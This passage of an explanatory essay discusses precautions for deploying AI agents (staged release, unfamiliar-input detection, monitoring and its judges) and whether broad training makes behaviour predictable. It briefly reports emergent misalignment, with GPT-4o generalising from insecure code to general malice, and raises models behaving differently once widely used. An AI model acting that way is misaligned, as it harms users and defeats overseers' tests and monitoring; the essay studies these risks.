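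A small first stage can still miss rare failures. If 1,000 uses pass without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Staged release also can't rule out that a model will behave well while few people use it but differently later, or that people will invent new uses only once it is widely available.

Another precaution is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 invoices are of an unfamiliar kind, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary invoices. It will flag 90 unfamiliar invoices and 495 ordinary ones, and miss 10 unfamiliar ones. Staff who find that about five out of six warnings are false may start to ignore them. The detector also responds only to how an input looks, so it would miss a change in the customer's rules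 about which suppliers to pay. In the research on emergent misalignment, many of the questions that led to bad answers were ordinary.

Monitoring looks for failures after they happen, so it works best when people can notice and undo them, as they sometimes can with a wrong payment but not with a leaked password. Monitoring also needs a judge to decide whether each result was a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* lists the weaknesses of the available judges: human raters disagree, users report only some problems, and models that act as judges can favour longer answers or answers like their own. Replacing the judge may change the measured failure rate even if the agent stays the same.

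These precautions work better in combination. Restricting the operating domain excludes many untested cases, staged release limits how many people an unexpected failure can affect, and monitoring shortens the time before someone responds. All three depend on failures being visible, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

### Whether broad training solves the problem

Some researchers expect that predicting transfer between very different tasks will matter less as training gets broader, because a model trained on text in hundreds of languages, computer code, medical notes and the rules of thousands of games will rarely receive a request that is far from everything in its training data. They see the difficulty of predicting such transfer as mainly a problem for narrow systems such as OpenAI Five.

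Optimists also point out that findings about neural networks have often held for longer than there was reason to expect. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They kept finding them in new kinds of network, and training on such examples remained the main partial remedy. From about 2016, researchers found that pretraining reduced the amount of labelled data a network needed. The amount kept falling as pretraining grew and improved, until language models could pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Biology provides an encouraging precedent, since much of what researchers learned from bacteria and the viruses that infect them also applied to humans.

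The same optimism can apply to a single model. A network that is accurate on varied data doesn't usually respond at random to unfamiliar input. If the invoice agent has seen only British invoices and meets the Danish amount "1.250,00", it might read it as 1,250 or 1.25, but not as the supplier's name. When there are only a few plausible interpretations, a few examples may be enough to teach the model the right one. Similarly, if "do what the customer wants" is one of a few natural ways for a model to generalise from its training, developers may need only a little more evidence to steer the model towards it.

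This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour more often than chaos, but a customer who owes 1,250 kroner needs to know which sensible interpretation the agent will choose. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. Ordinary tests can't tell such networks apart. A test with a Danish invoice could, but only if somebody thinks to include one. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, one natural way for it to generalise turned out to be general malice, which nobody had thought to rule out.

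The findings that lasted are also mostly about the direction of an effect, not its size. Someone who predicted in 2013 that adversarial examples would persist was right, but could not have said how often a particular model would fail in a particular setting. The biologists could also check in human cells whether a result from bacteria held, while the developer of an unreleased model has no similar check.

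Broadly trained models also do badly at some ordinary tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 basic visual abilities. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent across the models, even as their overall scores rose, and no model correctly answered any of 62 per cent of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra was the best model on 11 of the 21 abilities but did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. Pictures of countable things must be very common in the training data, so wide coverage of a subject evidently doesn't guarantee the skill.

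People also use broader models for a wider range of tasks. Companies used translation programs only to translate, but they now let agents handle money, software and correspondence. Even if a smaller share of requests falls outside the training data, the total number of such requests may grow, and each may be able to do more harm.

A more modest proposal is to choose the breadth of the training data deliberately. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends a wider range of training examples as one of several ways to make models behave as intended. It describes the usual division into familiar and out-of-distribution cases as too coarse, and asks how far outside the training data a case is. That is the right question for a developer, but nobody has the measure of distance needed to answer it for very different tasks.

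Others hope to predict behaviour from the model itself instead of from tests. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit with eight employees, is looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do (Antena 3, *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, November 2026, an account of a New York Times article). Such a method could in principle cover situations that no tester had imagined. Mike Winer, a physicist who joined the group in 2024, told visiting mathematicians that AI was advancing much faster than expected and that the group had no answers yet.
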